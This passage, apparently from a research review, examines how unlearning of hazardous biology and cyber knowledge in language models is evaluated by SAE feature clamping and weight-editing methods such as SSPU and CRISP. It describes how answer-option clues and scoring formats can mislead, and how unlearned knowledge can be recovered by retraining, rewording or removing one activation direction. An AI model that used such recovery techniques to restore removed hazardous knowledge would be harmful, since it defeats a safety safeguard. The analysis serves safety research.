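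### Clues in the answer options

Without seeing the question, gemma-2b-it could answer 39 of its 172 reliable questions in every order of the answer options, and 72 in at least 20 orders. On WMDP-Bio as a whole, a model that always picked the longest option would score 42%, 17 points above random guessing.

Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also usually correct, and Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it tends to choose them whatever the other options are. It chose "All of the above" even when reordering put it first. Unless "Both A and B" is rewritten after reordering, it refers to the intended statements in only 4 of the 24 orders, yet it is scored as correct in all of them. A model can pass the filter on such a question only by choosing the phrase regardless of its meaning.

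Other models can use such clues too. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions without seeing the question text. Three independent random guesses would all be correct on only about 20. The other 868 questions form WMDP-Bio Robust, which would be a better test of clamping.

However, a model that answers from the options alone isn't always taking a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that the model may infer the question from the options and then use real knowledge to answer it. *BenchMarker* therefore flags a question only if models can answer it from the options and the question they infer doesn't match the original. The options of question 841 mention captive bats, antibiotic resistance and human activities, which give a fair idea of what it asks, so some of the 39 questions, like this one, may still test biology.

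Clues in the answer options can also make forgotten knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at cybersecurity questions after an attempt to undo unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B. The longest option was correct for 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but for only 1 of the other 7. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. The pattern suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model had partly regained an ability to guess from such clues.

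### Why the scoring method matters

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that common tests can overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten.

A test meant to recover old knowledge can teach the model something new. In one experiment, researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about those authors before the training. Accuracy that returns after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about specially optimised prompts, which they estimate can hold enough information to specify many of the answers. The estimate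 doesn't show that the prompts contain those answers.

This is a smaller problem for clamping, because an experimenter can test the clamped model directly without retraining it. The format of the test matters more. Feng and colleagues describe two ways to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question:

letter scoring: choose the letter ℓ with the highest Pr(ℓ | question and options)

text scoring: choose the answer a with the highest (1/|a|) log Pr(a | question)

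where |a| is the answer's length. Letter scoring requires the model to match a statement to its letter, while text scoring measures how probable the statement itself is.

The answer format can change whether the knowledge appears to be gone. After an attempt to recover WMDP-Bio knowledge, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they scored the model's choice of letter, but 26.3% when they checked the text it generated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score about 25% on the letters but not in free text. In another experiment, they searched for short prompts that would elicit the right answer from Zephyr-7B and two unlearned versions of it. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made the right answer harder to elicit than in the original model, but negative preference optimisation (NPO), another fine-tuning method, tended to make it easier.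 When the model only had to choose a letter, both methods made it slightly harder.

Clamping studies measure forgetting mainly by multiple-choice accuracy. If a clamp disrupts the model's ability to match a statement to its answer letter, the model will appear to have forgotten the fact when scored by letter, even though it may still give the true statement a high probability. Farrell and colleagues mention case studies using prompts without answer options, but report no results from them.

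Scores based on text can mislead too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked what language an invented author writes in. Unlearning lowered a probability score for the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and a word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's response still contained "English", the fact it was supposed to forget.

Feng and colleagues recommend limiting the information that a test adds and reporting results across several formats. They also point out that a positive result on a memorisation test strongly suggests that the information is present, but a negative one is inconclusive. Similarly, if a clamped model reliably gives the right answer in at least one format, it can still use the knowledge, but wrong answers in one format don't show that the knowledge is unavailable.

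Another approach is to look inside the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses SAEs to test whether forgotten features can be restored in the activations, without retraining a model for comparison. Restoring them at the clamped layer wouldn't show whether the knowledge had survived the clamp, because adding (f_i + c) v_i back exactly undoes the edit. But an experimenter could leave the clamp on and train a simple classifier to identify the right statement from the activations of later layers. If the classifier worked on new questions, and clues such as length couldn't explain its success, the information would still be in the model even though the model wasn't using it to answer.

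### Using SAE features to change the weights

Farrell and colleagues suggested extending their method to the weights, and two later methods use SAE features for this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, call theirs SSPU. It first ranks features by their average squared activation on the forget set. The decoder vectors of the highest-ranked features define a "relevant" subspace, and those of the lowest-ranked features define an "irrelevant" one. Fine-tuning then minimises

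L = ‖h_forget − t‖² + α ‖h_retain − h_old‖² + λ Σ ‖(I − Q)(p − p₀)‖²

The target t is a random vector projected onto the irrelevant subspace and scaled to a fixed length. Q projects onto the relevant subspace, and p and p₀ are a weight matrix's current and original values. The first two terms are the same as in RMU, except that t is limited to the irrelevant subspace. The last term discourages weight changes outside the relevant subspace.

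Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to every relevant direction, but their procedure doesn't guarantee this because it makes vectors orthogonal only within each subspace. Their main experiments used 1,024 features, and gemma-2-2b's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. If each subspace had 1,024 dimensions and the two were unrelated, about 44% of the target's squared length would lie in the relevant subspace on average.

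SSPU was tested on the cybersecurity questions and on three measures of other abilities, including TruthfulQA (truthful answers) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows accuracy for gemma-2-2b-it.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
| One feature clamped to −200 | 29.94% | 35.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
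| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |

SSPU did best on the cybersecurity questions and kept most of the other abilities. It was less successful on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.33% to 23.35%.

A feature that responds to cyber threats should rarely activate on school mathematics, so the clamp's scores of exactly zero there suggest that the feature was active far too widely or that the output was unusable. Muhamed and colleagues clamped five biology features to −200 in the same model, which kept at least 99% of its MMLU accuracy. The table is therefore weak evidence that weight editing is generally better than clamping.

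Wang and colleagues also reworded the cybersecurity questions. The clamped model's accuracy rose again, and on some versions it reached the unmodified model's accuracy on the original questions, while SSPU's stayed at or below 25%. This suggests that the clamped model could still use much of the knowledge, though the rewording may also have made some questions easier. Wang and colleagues don't report the unmodified model's scores on the reworded questions, which would have shown whether it did.

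The other method, CRISP, keeps biology features inactive instead of pushing activations towards a target. Ashuach and colleagues select features that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then fine-tune the model to lower those features' activations on the hazardous text, while keeping the model's activations on harmless text close to their original values. The table shows their biology results for Gemma-2-2B. For fluency, a language model rated text about biology from 0 to 2.

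| Method | WMDP-Bio | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
| RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |

RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly more, but CRISP preserved ordinary biology knowledge much better. In Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP did better than RMU on both measures, reducing WMDP-Bio accuracy from 68.29% to 30.93%.

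Changing the weights makes an edit persistent, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. RMU also changes the weights, yet the Zephyr model edited with RMU regained most of its lost biology performance when Arditi and Chughtai removed a single direction from its activations.

CRISP's training can only push the selected SAE features towards zero, because their activations can't be negative, yet accuracy on hazardous biology drops almost to the level of guessing. This doesn't show that ordinary zero ablation would work, because fine-tuning can also weaken related features and change the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Fine-tuning may even push the residual stream's component along a feature's decoder vector below its usual level, as a negative clamp does, while the feature's measured activation stays at zero. Measuring that component in a CRISP model would show whether this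 happens.
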